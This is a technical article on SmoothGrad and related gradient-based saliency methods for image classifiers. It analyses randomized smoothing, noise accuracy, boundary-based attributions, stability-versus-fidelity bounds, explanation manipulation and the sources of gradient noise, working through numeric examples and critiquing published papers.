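The guarantee covers the classifier that takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of x, not the network itself. The network's prediction at x doesn't affect the result, because noisy copies almost never equal x. Suppose the network predicts B in a tiny region around x and A everywhere else. The network then classifies almost all copies as A, so the theorem certifies A with a large radius even though the network predicts B at x. The networks in the table were also unusual because Cohen and colleagues trained them on noisy images so that they would classify noisy copies well.

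A later generalisation, which Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote, extends the result to averaged probabilities. An average probability of 0.9 for one of two classes also gives a radius of 0.32. Averaged scores have no comparable guarantee without a separate limit on how fast they change, because a few copies with extreme scores can outweigh all the others. In the first row of the table with 60% of votes for A, the theorem certifies A within a radius of 0.06 at σ = 0.25, while SmoothGrad explains a model that predicts B.

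Counting the predicted classes during a SmoothGrad run needs no extra passes through the network. With few copies, the guarantee is modest. If the network assigns all 50 noisy copies to the class that the user named in advance, we can be 99.9% confident that the class's true share of predictions under noise is at least 87%, which gives a radius of 0.28 at σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds. But 50 copies are enough to notice that a map explains a class that is not the network's most common prediction under noise.

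### When noise changes the winner

Suppose a network with one input feature predicts A only within 0.1 of x. With σ = 0.2, 38% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so B wins the vote. A can still have the higher average score if its margin there is large enough. With a margin of 5 inside the range and −1 outside it, the average margin is about 1.3.

With more features, the outcome depends on the shape of A's region. If only one feature has to stay within 0.1, A still gets 38% of the votes. If the region is a disc of radius 0.1 in two dimensions, A gets 12%, and if it is a ball of the same radius in ten dimensions, A gets fewer than one vote in four million. If the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary 0.1 away, A gets 69% and wins.

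Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that any bounded region shrinks with enough noise and vanishes with more. With two classes, a ball-shaped region of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. They also show that a region shaped like a narrow cone retreats from its tip by a distance proportional to σ. Flat boundaries don't move. In a toy example in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), one class has almost no region left at σ = 4.

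For a 299-by-299 colour image and σ = 0.15, a ball-shaped decision region around the image would need a radius of about 78 for its class to win a vote among the noisy copies. Real decision regions are surely not balls, so photographs don't necessarily lose their class at 15% noise. But the calculation does raise the question of where the noisy copies lie in input space.

### How far away the copies lie

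Each of the 268,203 input values of such an image receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the total noise has a length of about

0.15 · √268,203 ≈ 78

in units of the range of one value. The length barely varies, and practically every copy lies between 77.3 and 78.0 away from the original. Nearly all of them are on a thin shell around the image, with almost none inside it. The distance is 26 times the largest radius in the table of certified accuracies.

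The copies have not necessarily crossed every boundary closer than 78. Along any one direction chosen in advance, a copy typically moves only 0.15, and only about one copy in 2,300 reaches a flat boundary 0.5 away in that direction. A SmoothGrad run with 50 copies may therefore never sample the far side of the nearest boundary, although each copy is more than 150 times as far from the image as that boundary is. The copies instead sample how the network responds when all pixels change at once, which can include crossing boundaries far from the nearest one.

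Cohen and colleagues observe that clean photographs and photographs with this much noise hardly overlap in input space. A network trained without noisy images may misclassify them, and its gradients on them may not resemble those on clean photographs.

### Accuracy under noise

ImageNet-C, a standard test of robustness to image corruptions, includes Gaussian noise at five severities. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the standard deviations as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for pixels between 0 and 1, with the noisy values clipped to that range. The 10–20% noise level that Smilkov and colleagues recommend for SmoothGrad therefore runs from just above the first severity to just above the third. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, visibly loses accuracy from the third severity on.

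Mohapatra and colleagues measured how accurately networks trained without noise classify by vote. They computed the accuracy for each class, and the table gives the median across classes. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

| σ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 78% |
| 0.12 | 15% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

At SmoothGrad's usual noise levels, the vote is therefore wrong for a large share of photographs that the network itself classifies correctly. The problem is worse for small images, as an observation by Cohen and colleagues would suggest. In a larger image, each part of an object covers more pixels, so the same noise per pixel hides less of it. Training on noisy images helps a great deal, and the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained this way reached 67% accuracy at σ = 0.25. But it doesn't help all classes equally. For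 CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at σ = 0.12, accuracy was 68% for the worst class and 93% for the best. At σ = 1, the figures were 21% and 73%.

More recent networks vary widely. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. These are four of their vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches before processing it:

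| Model | Patch size | Image size | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 16 | 224 | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| ViT-Base | 16 | 224 | 79.2% | 62.2% |
| ViT-Base | 16 | 384 | 81.1% | 60.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 16 | 384 | 78.4% | 30.5% |

The two ViT-Base models used the same training recipe, but the one with larger images did better on clean photographs and worse on noisy ones. A larger image can contain more usable information under noise without the network using it. Kim and colleagues found that larger patches and average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, also went with better results. They attribute both findings to the averaging of neighbouring pixels, which cancels some of the noise. Model size also mattered in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025), where a fivefold increase in noise reduced accuracy from 69.1% to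 35.0% for a normally trained ViT-Base and from 46.3% to 15.9% for a ViT-Tiny.

These last figures count correct predictions on single noisy images, so they don't show which label would win a vote over many noisy copies of the same image. They are also based on predicted labels, while SmoothGrad's smoothed model averages scores. Still, the same noise level can preserve most of one network's predictions and change most of another's, so two SmoothGrad maps made with σ = 0.15 may differ in how closely their smoothed models match the originals.

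### Explanations taken from the boundary itself

One can search for the decision boundary directly instead of relying on averaging to reveal it. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearby decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both do this, because the boundary has the same normal everywhere. In a ReLU network, the plain gradient may be normal to a segment of the boundary that isn't the nearest, as at (1.5, 1.6) in the two-unit network. It may even be normal only to the extension of a segment, which isn't part of the boundary.

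They defend SmoothGrad as a substitute for searching for x′, the closest input with a different prediction, because it takes less computation. Their theorem covers one-layer ReLU networks and compares the smoothed model's gradients at x and x′. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and they conclude that SmoothGrad approximates the normal of the nearest boundary better as the noise increases.

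Both gradients in the theorem belong to the smoothed model, so the conclusion doesn't follow for the original model's boundary. The theorem shows that the averaged gradient varies little between x and x′, but not that it is close to the original normal at x′. In the two-unit network, the averaged gradients of the margin at (1, 0.9) and (1.5, 1.6) both approach (−0.5, 1.5) as σ grows, which is 18° away from the true normal and has the wrong sign for the first feature. Very strong noise makes the averaged gradient almost the same everywhere, whatever the boundary near x looks like.

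Their own methods start from x′, the boundary point closest to x. Finding it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so they run several adversarial attacks and keep the closest successful result. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's score at x′. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) averages the gradients along the line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by x − x′. Integrated Gradients does the same with a reference image in place of x′.

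BSM still uses the score of a single class, so it isn't exactly normal to the boundary, and adding the same shift to every class's score can still change it. At (1, 0.75), the boundary point closest to (1, 0.9), the gradient of A's score is (1, 5), which is 11° from the normal. With the shift from the beginning of this section, the gradient becomes (5, 0), which runs along the boundary. Replacing the score with the margin between the two classes that meet at x′ would solve both problems.

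Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions made robust by training on adversarially altered images. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the plain gradient and BSM was 8.48 for the standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for the robust ones. They take this as evidence that gradients of robust networks align better with the boundary. But robust training also tends to shorten gradients, which reduces the distance even if the alignment stays the same. Measuring the angle between the plain gradient and BSM would separate the two explanations.

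They also checked how well each method's map matched a box drawn around the object. The table gives the share of the attribution inside the box:

| Method | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Moving the gradient to the boundary made no difference to this measure. SmoothGrad did slightly better than BIG on the standard network without searching for the boundary, although BIG was ahead on the other three measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that one boundary segment isn't enough to capture the relevant features, and that BIG does better because it uses several. Comparison with the boxes can't show whether that is right, because a network may also rely on the background.

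## Where the smoothed and the original gradients part ways

In the two-unit network, averaging changed the gradient at (1, 0.9) from (1, 5) to (1.48, 4.52), and the second feature still had the larger component. Averaging can also change which feature has the larger component. Fast oscillations caused this in the earlier rippled scores, but a single kink some distance from the input is enough to cause it.

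### A feature with no effect at the input

Consider the score

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 10·max(0, x₂ − 0.3)

at the origin, where its gradient is (0.5, 0). The second feature has no effect until it rises by 0.3, and beyond that point the score climbs steeply. Noise carries some copies past the threshold, and each of them adds a slope of 10 to the average. The averaged derivative for x₂ is therefore 10 times the share of copies that get there:

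| σ | Copies past the threshold | Averaged gradient | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | (0.5, 0) | x₁ |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | (0.5, 0.01) | x₁ |
| 0.15 | 2.3% | (0.5, 0.23) | x₁ |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | (0.5, 0.67) | x₂ |
| 0.3 | 15.9% | (0.5, 1.59) | x₂ |

The order flips at a σ of about 0.18. If the features have a range of 1, this is within the 10–20% noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. With 50 copies at σ = 0.2, the order also varies from run to run. x₂ comes first only if at least three copies pass the threshold, and in about a third of runs fewer than three do.

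The smoothed score gives little warning of this. At σ = 0.2 it is 0.06 at the origin, where the original score is 0.

Which ranking is more useful depends on the size of the change. Raising x₁ by h adds 0.5h to the score, while raising x₂ by h adds nothing up to h = 0.3 and 10(h − 0.3) after that. So x₁ has the larger effect for rises up to about 0.32, and x₂ does for larger rises.

The averaged map misleads someone who wants to know what produced the present score or which tiny change would alter it, because x₂ did not contribute to the score and a tiny change in it has no effect. The map also suggests that lowering x₂ would lower the score, when lowering it does nothing. The value of 0.67 for x₂ is an average over noisy copies, most of which have a slope of 0 in x₂ and the rest a slope of 10.

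The same map is helpful if x₂ is a measurement with a typical error of 0.2. The noisy copies then resemble values that x₂ might really have, and there is a 7% chance that the true value is already past the threshold, which a plain gradient of 0 doesn't show. The variance of the gradients, which is 6.2 for x₂ and 0 for x₁, helps to interpret the average because it shows that the 0.67 comes from a few copies with steep gradients and not from a steady trend.

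If x₂ never exceeds 0.3 in practice, though, the steep part of the score covers only inputs that don't occur. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves in general that a function's derivatives perpendicular to the surface where real data lie can take any value without changing the function on that surface. The function's behaviour away from real data can therefore alter an averaged map while the outputs on real data stay the same.

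### A limit on the gap, and why ReLU networks escape it

For smooth scores there is a simple limit on the explanation gap. Suppose that the gradient is β-Lipschitz, which means that the gradients at two inputs never differ by more than β times the distance between the inputs. Then, with d features,

‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ E‖∇f(x + ε) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β·E‖ε‖ ≤ βσ√d

The first step holds because an average of vectors is never longer than their average length. The second applies the Lipschitz condition to each noisy copy, and the third holds because Gaussian noise in d features has an average length of at most σ√d.

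This limit is often loose because it ignores cancellation. For f(x) = x², the gradient varies across the noisy copies, but the differences cancel in the average and the gap is zero. For the rippled score x + 0.1·sin(50x), β is 250. At x = 0 and σ = 0.02, the limit is 5 and the actual gap is 1.97. Halving the noise halves the limit to 2.5, but reduces the gap to 0.59.

If no gradient is longer than M, the gap also can't exceed 2M. For a 299-by-299 colour image with σ = 0.15, σ√d ≈ 78, so the Lipschitz limit is tighter than 2M only if β is below M/39. The gradient would then have to change by less than M over a distance of 39, which is far larger than the distance between an image and a copy with visible noise in only a few pixels.

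ReLU networks have no finite β. In the example, the gradients at x₂ = 0.299 and x₂ = 0.301 differ by 10, although the inputs are 0.002 apart. The ratio is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach the kink from opposite sides.

With a finite β, a small enough σ keeps the gap small at every input. But in a ReLU network, however small σ is, some inputs are so close to a kink that nearly half of their noisy copies cross it. Just below x₂ = 0.3, for example, the plain derivative is 0 and the averaged one is almost 5.

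A different limit does apply to ReLU networks. The averaged gradient weights each region's gradient by the share of noisy copies that land there. The gap is therefore at most the share of copies that leave the input's own region, multiplied by the largest difference between that region's gradient and any other region's. In the example at σ = 0.2, the limit is 6.7% of 10, or 0.67, which equals the actual gap. The limit is much less useful for images, because nearly every copy may leave the region.

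### Stability across training runs

In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) prove a bound of the same form for neural networks. They define the fidelity error as the largest expected distance, over all training sets and inputs, between the averaged and the plain gradient, and show that it is at most Λσ√m. Here m is the number of input features, and Λ depends on how much each layer's weights can lengthen a vector.

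The theorem's stated conditions on the activation function admit ReLU, but its proof also requires the activation function's slope to change gradually. Without that requirement the bound can fail, as it does for max(0, x), a two-layer network with both weights equal to 1. Here Λ = 1, so the bound is σ. Just to the left of zero, the plain gradient is 0 and the averaged one is nearly 0.5, so the gap between them exceeds the bound for any σ below 0.5. The ResNets in the paper's experiments use ReLU, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even where the theorem applies, an upper bound that rises with σ doesn't prove that the gap itself rises.

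Their other bound concerns stability, by which they mean how much a map depends on the particular images in the training set. They imagine replacing one training image, retraining the network and computing the map for the same input again. Their bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for the plain gradient multiplied by

(K/σ)^(1/(1 + a))

where K depends on the weights, and a on the training step size and the smoothness of the training loss.

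Ye and Farnia describe this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, which is accurate only if a is close to 0. With a = 1, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29%. Smoothing also improves the bound only if σ is larger than K. If no layer can lengthen a vector, K is 1 for a network with two layers and 0.02 for one with 50. For the two-layer network, σ must therefore exceed 1, which is the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1.

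The bound goes to zero as σ grows, but this is weak evidence that networks agree. The proof rescales noisy copies that are too long, which also limits the size of the scores. If no score is larger than F, Stein's form implies that the gradient of the smoothed score has length at most F/σ. As σ grows, every network's map therefore shrinks towards zero, which brings the maps close to each other.

Retraining a network for every replaced image would take too much computation, so in their experiments Ye and Farnia split the training data into two disjoint parts and trained one network on each. They used ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet with 500,000 images per part. As the noise level σ rose, the two networks' averaged maps grew closer to each other, and each grew farther from the plain gradient.

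Both trends could arise partly because averaging gradients that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. This shortening tends to bring two maps closer together and can take each further from its original. Comparisons that don't depend on length are more informative, and Ye and Farnia report two, SSIM and pixel overlap, for 512 ImageNet photographs at 15% noise with 100 noisy copies of each. SSIM measures how similar two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. The overlap is calculated from the 500 brightest pixels of each map, by dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

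| Networks compared | SSIM, plain | SSIM, averaged | Overlap, plain | Overlap, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

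Averaging roughly doubled the overlap in most rows. But at an overlap of 0.122, the two maps share only about 109 of their 500 brightest pixels, compared with 57 before averaging and about 5 by chance. Even for two networks with the same architecture and training recipe, most of the brightest pixels still differ. Smoothness alone may explain part of the rise in SSIM, as with the similarity scores of Bansal and colleagues.

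Ye and Farnia may have averaged squared gradients in their experiments, although the theorems concern the average of signed gradients. They computed the gradient maps with PAIR's library, which squares the gradients before averaging unless the user turns this off, and they don't mention the setting. If they kept the default, their experiments tested SmoothGrad-Squared.

Stability and fidelity seem to matter for different purposes. Some researchers use a network to learn about the world, for example to find which parts of an eye photograph relate to anaemia. A pattern that appears in only one of two equally good networks is probably an accident of training, and losing it does these researchers little harm. But someone who wants to know why one particular network misclassified a photograph may need to see that pattern.

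### Measuring the gap through spatial detail

Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on smoothness and faithfulness, define the explanation gap for a whole data set:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The integral runs over the training data, and f̃ is the surrogate, the model an explanation method actually describes. For SmoothGrad, the surrogate is f_σ, so G sums the squared gap from the earlier error formula over many inputs. The plain gradient has no surrogate, so its gap is zero. The total depends on the data and the number of features, so it isn't directly comparable across data sets.

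Many explanation methods have no explicit surrogate whose gradient one could compute. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore use a proxy, which they calculate from the finished maps:

1. Replace each pixel's value with its rank within the map.
2. Decompose the map into waves across the picture, from broad patches to pixel-by-pixel speckle, and compute the power at each frequency.
3. Average the frequencies, weighted by power. The result is the map's expected frequency.
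4. Take the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the plain gradient map and the other map.

These frequencies are spatial, whereas the 2024 paper by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour analysed oscillations in the score. A theorem in the 2025 paper connects the two for trained networks and data in which neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The connection doesn't always hold, since the linear chessboard score has very fine spatial detail but no oscillation.

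The following values are averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's scaling. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | Data | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Proxy for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, smooth activation | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

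SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% for the small ReLU network, by 6% for ResNet-50, and by less than 1% for the vision transformer. A large drop shows that the smoothed and original gradient maps differ, but the maps can also differ when the drop is small, because expected frequency doesn't measure where in the image the detail lies.

Suppose the plain gradient map for a row of eight pixels is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the averaged map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The maps highlight different pixels and the squared gap is 2, but their power spectra are identical, so the proxy is 0. Reversing the sign of every value in a map also leaves the proxy at 0. Mehrpanah and colleagues list the proxy's insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. It may be an advantage for comparing how fine two textures are, but an explanation that highlights the wrong part of the image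 is unfaithful even if its texture matches.

The results for Integrated Gradients show why a low proxy value can't be taken literally as a measure of faithfulness. This method averages gradients along a path and rescales the result pixel by pixel, so its map can differ greatly from the plain gradient. Yet its proxy value on the small ReLU network is 0.007, about a fifteenth of SmoothGrad's, which on a literal reading would make it about fifteen times as faithful.

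The low value for the vision transformer is suspect for a similar reason. Its first layer applies the same filters to every patch, so the gradient within a patch is always a mixture of the same filter patterns, with or without noise. Averaging can change the mixture, and therefore where the map is bright, while leaving the texture about equally fine. Averaging too few copies also leaves sampling error, which keeps the map speckled and the proxy small. The published table lists neither the number of copies nor the noise level.

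Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that the network behaves like a certain type of kernel method. A kernel method predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples, and the kernel's width sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They justify the proxy by showing that, under this assumption, it grows at the same rate as the gap when the width changes. At best, this supports using the proxy to compare networks of different sharpness. It doesn't show that two maps of the same photograph agree.

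For SmoothGrad, a proxy is unnecessary, because the averaged map estimates the surrogate's gradient directly. One can split the noisy copies into two halves, compute a map from each, and take

(SG₁ − ∇f(x)) · (SG₂ − ∇f(x))

The sampling errors of the two halves are independent, so on average this product equals the squared gap. Computing the product takes only one extra backward pass, for the plain gradient. With few copies it is imprecise and can be negative, but averaging it over many inputs would estimate G up to a scale factor.

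### Networks with smooth activations

The second row of the table comes from a network that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with softplus in place of ReLU. Softplus is the function

ln(1 + exp(s·z)) / s

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around z = 0. The sharpness s sets how quickly this happens, and a very large s gives practically a ReLU. Since the slope never changes faster than s/4, a network of softplus units has no jumps in its gradient, and over any bounded set of inputs it has a finite β.

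The network in the table has s = 0.9. Its plain gradient map has an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than the 0.286 of the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and there is no gap because the map shows the network's own gradient. Sharper activation functions also generally went with higher expected frequencies in ten training runs on each of Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette.

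This approach changes the model instead of the explanation, so it can't explain a ReLU network that is already in use. It can also reduce accuracy. To compare networks at a similar level of performance, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy, which was only 60% for Imagenette. When they removed the cap, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy than the ReLU network. Their conclusion that smoother explanations need not compromise faithfulness leaves out this loss of accuracy.

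Gradient maps depend on more than the activation function. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made the maps considerably more detailed, while adding Gaussian noise to the training images made almost no difference. In vision transformers, the expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, a smoother activation function, although the theory predicts a lower frequency for GELU. SmoothGrad's proxy value was 0.000 for both.

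### Stable maps and faithful maps

An explanation is stable, or robust, if small changes to the input barely affect it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help researchers find explanations that accurately reflect a model's reasoning. The example from the beginning of this section shows why the one property doesn't guarantee the other. Here is the derivative for x₂ on either side of the kink:

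| Method | x₂ = 0.299 | x₂ = 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 10 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 4.96 | 5.04 |
| Always answering 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad is stable, but it is wrong about tiny changes at both inputs, where the plain gradient is correct. Stability alone doesn't show that a method describes the model, since a method that always answers 3 is perfectly stable and doesn't depend on the model.

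Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that instability can still be a practical problem. They altered photographs almost imperceptibly so that the explanation changed to one they had chosen, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. In one case, the altered image's map showed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

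To find such an image, they used gradient descent to minimise the distance between the image's map and the target map, plus a penalty for changing the network's outputs. Gradient descent needs the derivative of the map, which is zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network, so they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and then checked the result on the original network.

"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" tests six explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on VGG-16, a convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. In every case, small changes to the photograph made its explanation map resemble a chosen target map, while the predicted class stayed the same and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Results were comparable for three other architectures and for CIFAR-10.

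Dombrowski and colleagues emphasise that a doctor who relies on such a map could be badly misled. But for the plain gradient, the map of the altered image still gives the network's true derivatives at that image. The experiment shows that these derivatives can change drastically over a tiny distance, so they are a poor guide to anything beyond that distance.

The explanation is geometric. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the score is constant, so it can turn sharply over a short step along that surface only if the surface is strongly curved. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most C·s times the distance along the surface, where C depends on the weights. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound does not limit how much the gradient can turn.

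They therefore recommend replacing ReLU with softplus at a low sharpness, around s = 1, when computing explanations. Unlike Mehrpanah and colleagues, they don't retrain the network, so the explanation again describes a surrogate for the original network. They prove that, for a single ReLU unit, this is equivalent to averaging over noise with a nearly Gaussian distribution. In the kink example, softplus with s = 9 gives a derivative of 0.63 for x₂ at the origin, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 0.67. For deeper networks, they report only that the two kinds of map look similar. But softplus takes much less computation because it needs only one backward pass.

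Lowering the sharpness, or raising the noise in SmoothGrad, made the maps of altered images resemble those of the original images again. Both methods were also harder to manipulate when attacked directly. These results are good evidence of stability, but they don't test whether the smoothed maps describe the ReLU network correctly, since a map that never changed would also have passed.

There is nonetheless an argument that a faithful explanation must be somewhat stable. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to chosen changes of the input, and takes the worst case over nearby inputs. If the explanation varies much more than the model, this worst-case error can't fall below a certain level. This is because at least one explanation must predict the response wrongly when two inputs have nearly the same response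 but very different explanations.

The kink example shows the effect for large changes. If x₂ rises by 1, the score rises by 9.99 starting from x₂ = 0.299 and by 10 starting from x₂ = 0.301. If x₂ falls by 1, the score hardly changes from either starting point. Across both inputs and directions, the plain gradient's worst error is about 10 and SmoothGrad's is about 5. For changes of 0.0001, the plain gradient is exact and SmoothGrad's slope is off by about 5. Whether a more stable explanation is more or less faithful can therefore depend on which changes it is supposed to predict.

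Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model provides robust explanations without losing faithfulness. For other models, adding a smoothing kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

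Averaging changes the gradient more at some inputs than at others. For the rippled score x + 0.1·sin(50x), averaging over noise with σ = 0.02 lowers the gradient at x = 0 from 6 to 4.0. At x = 0.0314, where the slope of the ripple passes through zero, the original gradient is 1, and the averaged gradient is also 1 at every noise level. Averaging still makes the map more stable around that input.

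## Whether the removed fluctuations matter to the original model

Averaging over noise removes the part of the gradient that varies between noisy copies of the image. If this part comes only from the network's architecture or its random starting weights, removing it may lose nothing that a user needs. But it is still part of the model's true gradient, and if someone can use it to alter the prediction with small changes to the image, an averaged map hides a real weakness of the network.

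### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied ReLU networks before any training. For their simplest networks, which take a single number as input and have 200 units in each hidden layer, they computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifts like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, and knowing the derivative at one input barely helps predict the derivative at the next.

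Balduzzi and colleagues explain why gradients at different inputs become less correlated with depth by counting paths through the network. A network's derivative is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two typical inputs activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other, so the share of active paths they have in common halves with each layer. Over L layers, the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

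Noisy copies of one photograph have more active units in common than two typical inputs do, but the same calculation shows that their gradients can still quickly become less similar with depth. If a copy keeps 95% of the active units in every layer, the correlation over 50 layers is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. At 99%, it is 0.61. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and their gradients shatter much more slowly. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7 for typical inputs, depending on how strongly the network scales down each layer's contribution.

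An untrained network has learned nothing about gazelles, so the fluctuations in its gradients can't reflect anything about them. Architecture is therefore a plausible source of fluctuations in trained networks too. But the analysis applies only at initialization, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The untrained network's derivatives are also correct, because the slope of its score really is that erratic. Any fluctuation that remained after training would likewise be a real feature of the trained network's score, even if it came from the architecture.

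### Pooling and striding

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the speckle to the layers where a network reduces the resolution of its internal maps. Many networks do this by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, only the position of that value receives a derivative. If a window contains 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the incoming derivative is 1, max-pooling passes back 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average pooling would pass back 0.25 to each position.

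Muzellec and colleagues measured the fine spatial detail of the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50 and found that it rose sharply at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile, while a version with average pooling had much less fine detail. VGG16 gave similar results. Striding, which moves the pooling window by more than one position at a time, also added fine detail in VGG16.

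These comparisons are good evidence that pooling produces the pattern, but the zeros are still correct. Raising the 0.4 to 0.45 has no effect on the output, because 0.5 is still the largest value. The zeros are misleading only for larger changes, which may make another value the largest. In a window containing only 0.5 and 0.4, noise with σ = 0.1 reverses their order in 24% of copies, so the averaged derivatives are 0.76 and 0.24.

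Muzellec and colleagues go further and treat the fine detail as uninformative. They removed it by filtering across the picture, whereas SmoothGrad averages over inputs. They used the filtered gradient to predict how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. The prediction errors were close to the full gradient's and lower than those of a shuffled or all-zero gradient.

How much this proves depends on which changes one tries. The linear score from earlier has a fine chessboard as its gradient, and filtering erases all of it. The resulting blank map correctly predicts that brightening the whole picture evenly has no effect, but it wrongly predicts the same for a change that follows the chessboard.

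Filtering also improved the maps' faithfulness scores, which Muzellec and colleagues define as insertion minus deletion. On ResNet50, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Insertion and deletion replace whole pixels, so these results support discarding fine detail when the question is about large changes to the input, but they don't test small changes.

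### Variation between training runs

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette from different random starting weights. Their accuracies were similar (87.4–89.1%), but their gradient maps of the same photograph differed greatly. For a photograph of a golf ball, a single network's map could highlight an area that had almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map.

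To measure this, they divided the length of the mean map by the length of the map of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks outweigh what the maps have in common. These are the ratios for Imagenette:

| Map | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |

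On CIFAR-10, adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients raised the ratio for all three networks, but never above 0.88. The rows use different numbers of images, so small differences mean little. Averaging over noisy inputs therefore leaves most of the variation between networks in place. Averaging over the networks themselves does remove it, raising the ratio about 5.5-fold with 30 networks.

The fluctuations that fade in this average aren't necessarily noise. Woerl and colleagues stress that the variability doesn't make any single map wrong. Like the researchers in the anaemia example, they want to use networks to learn about data, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a disease will develop.

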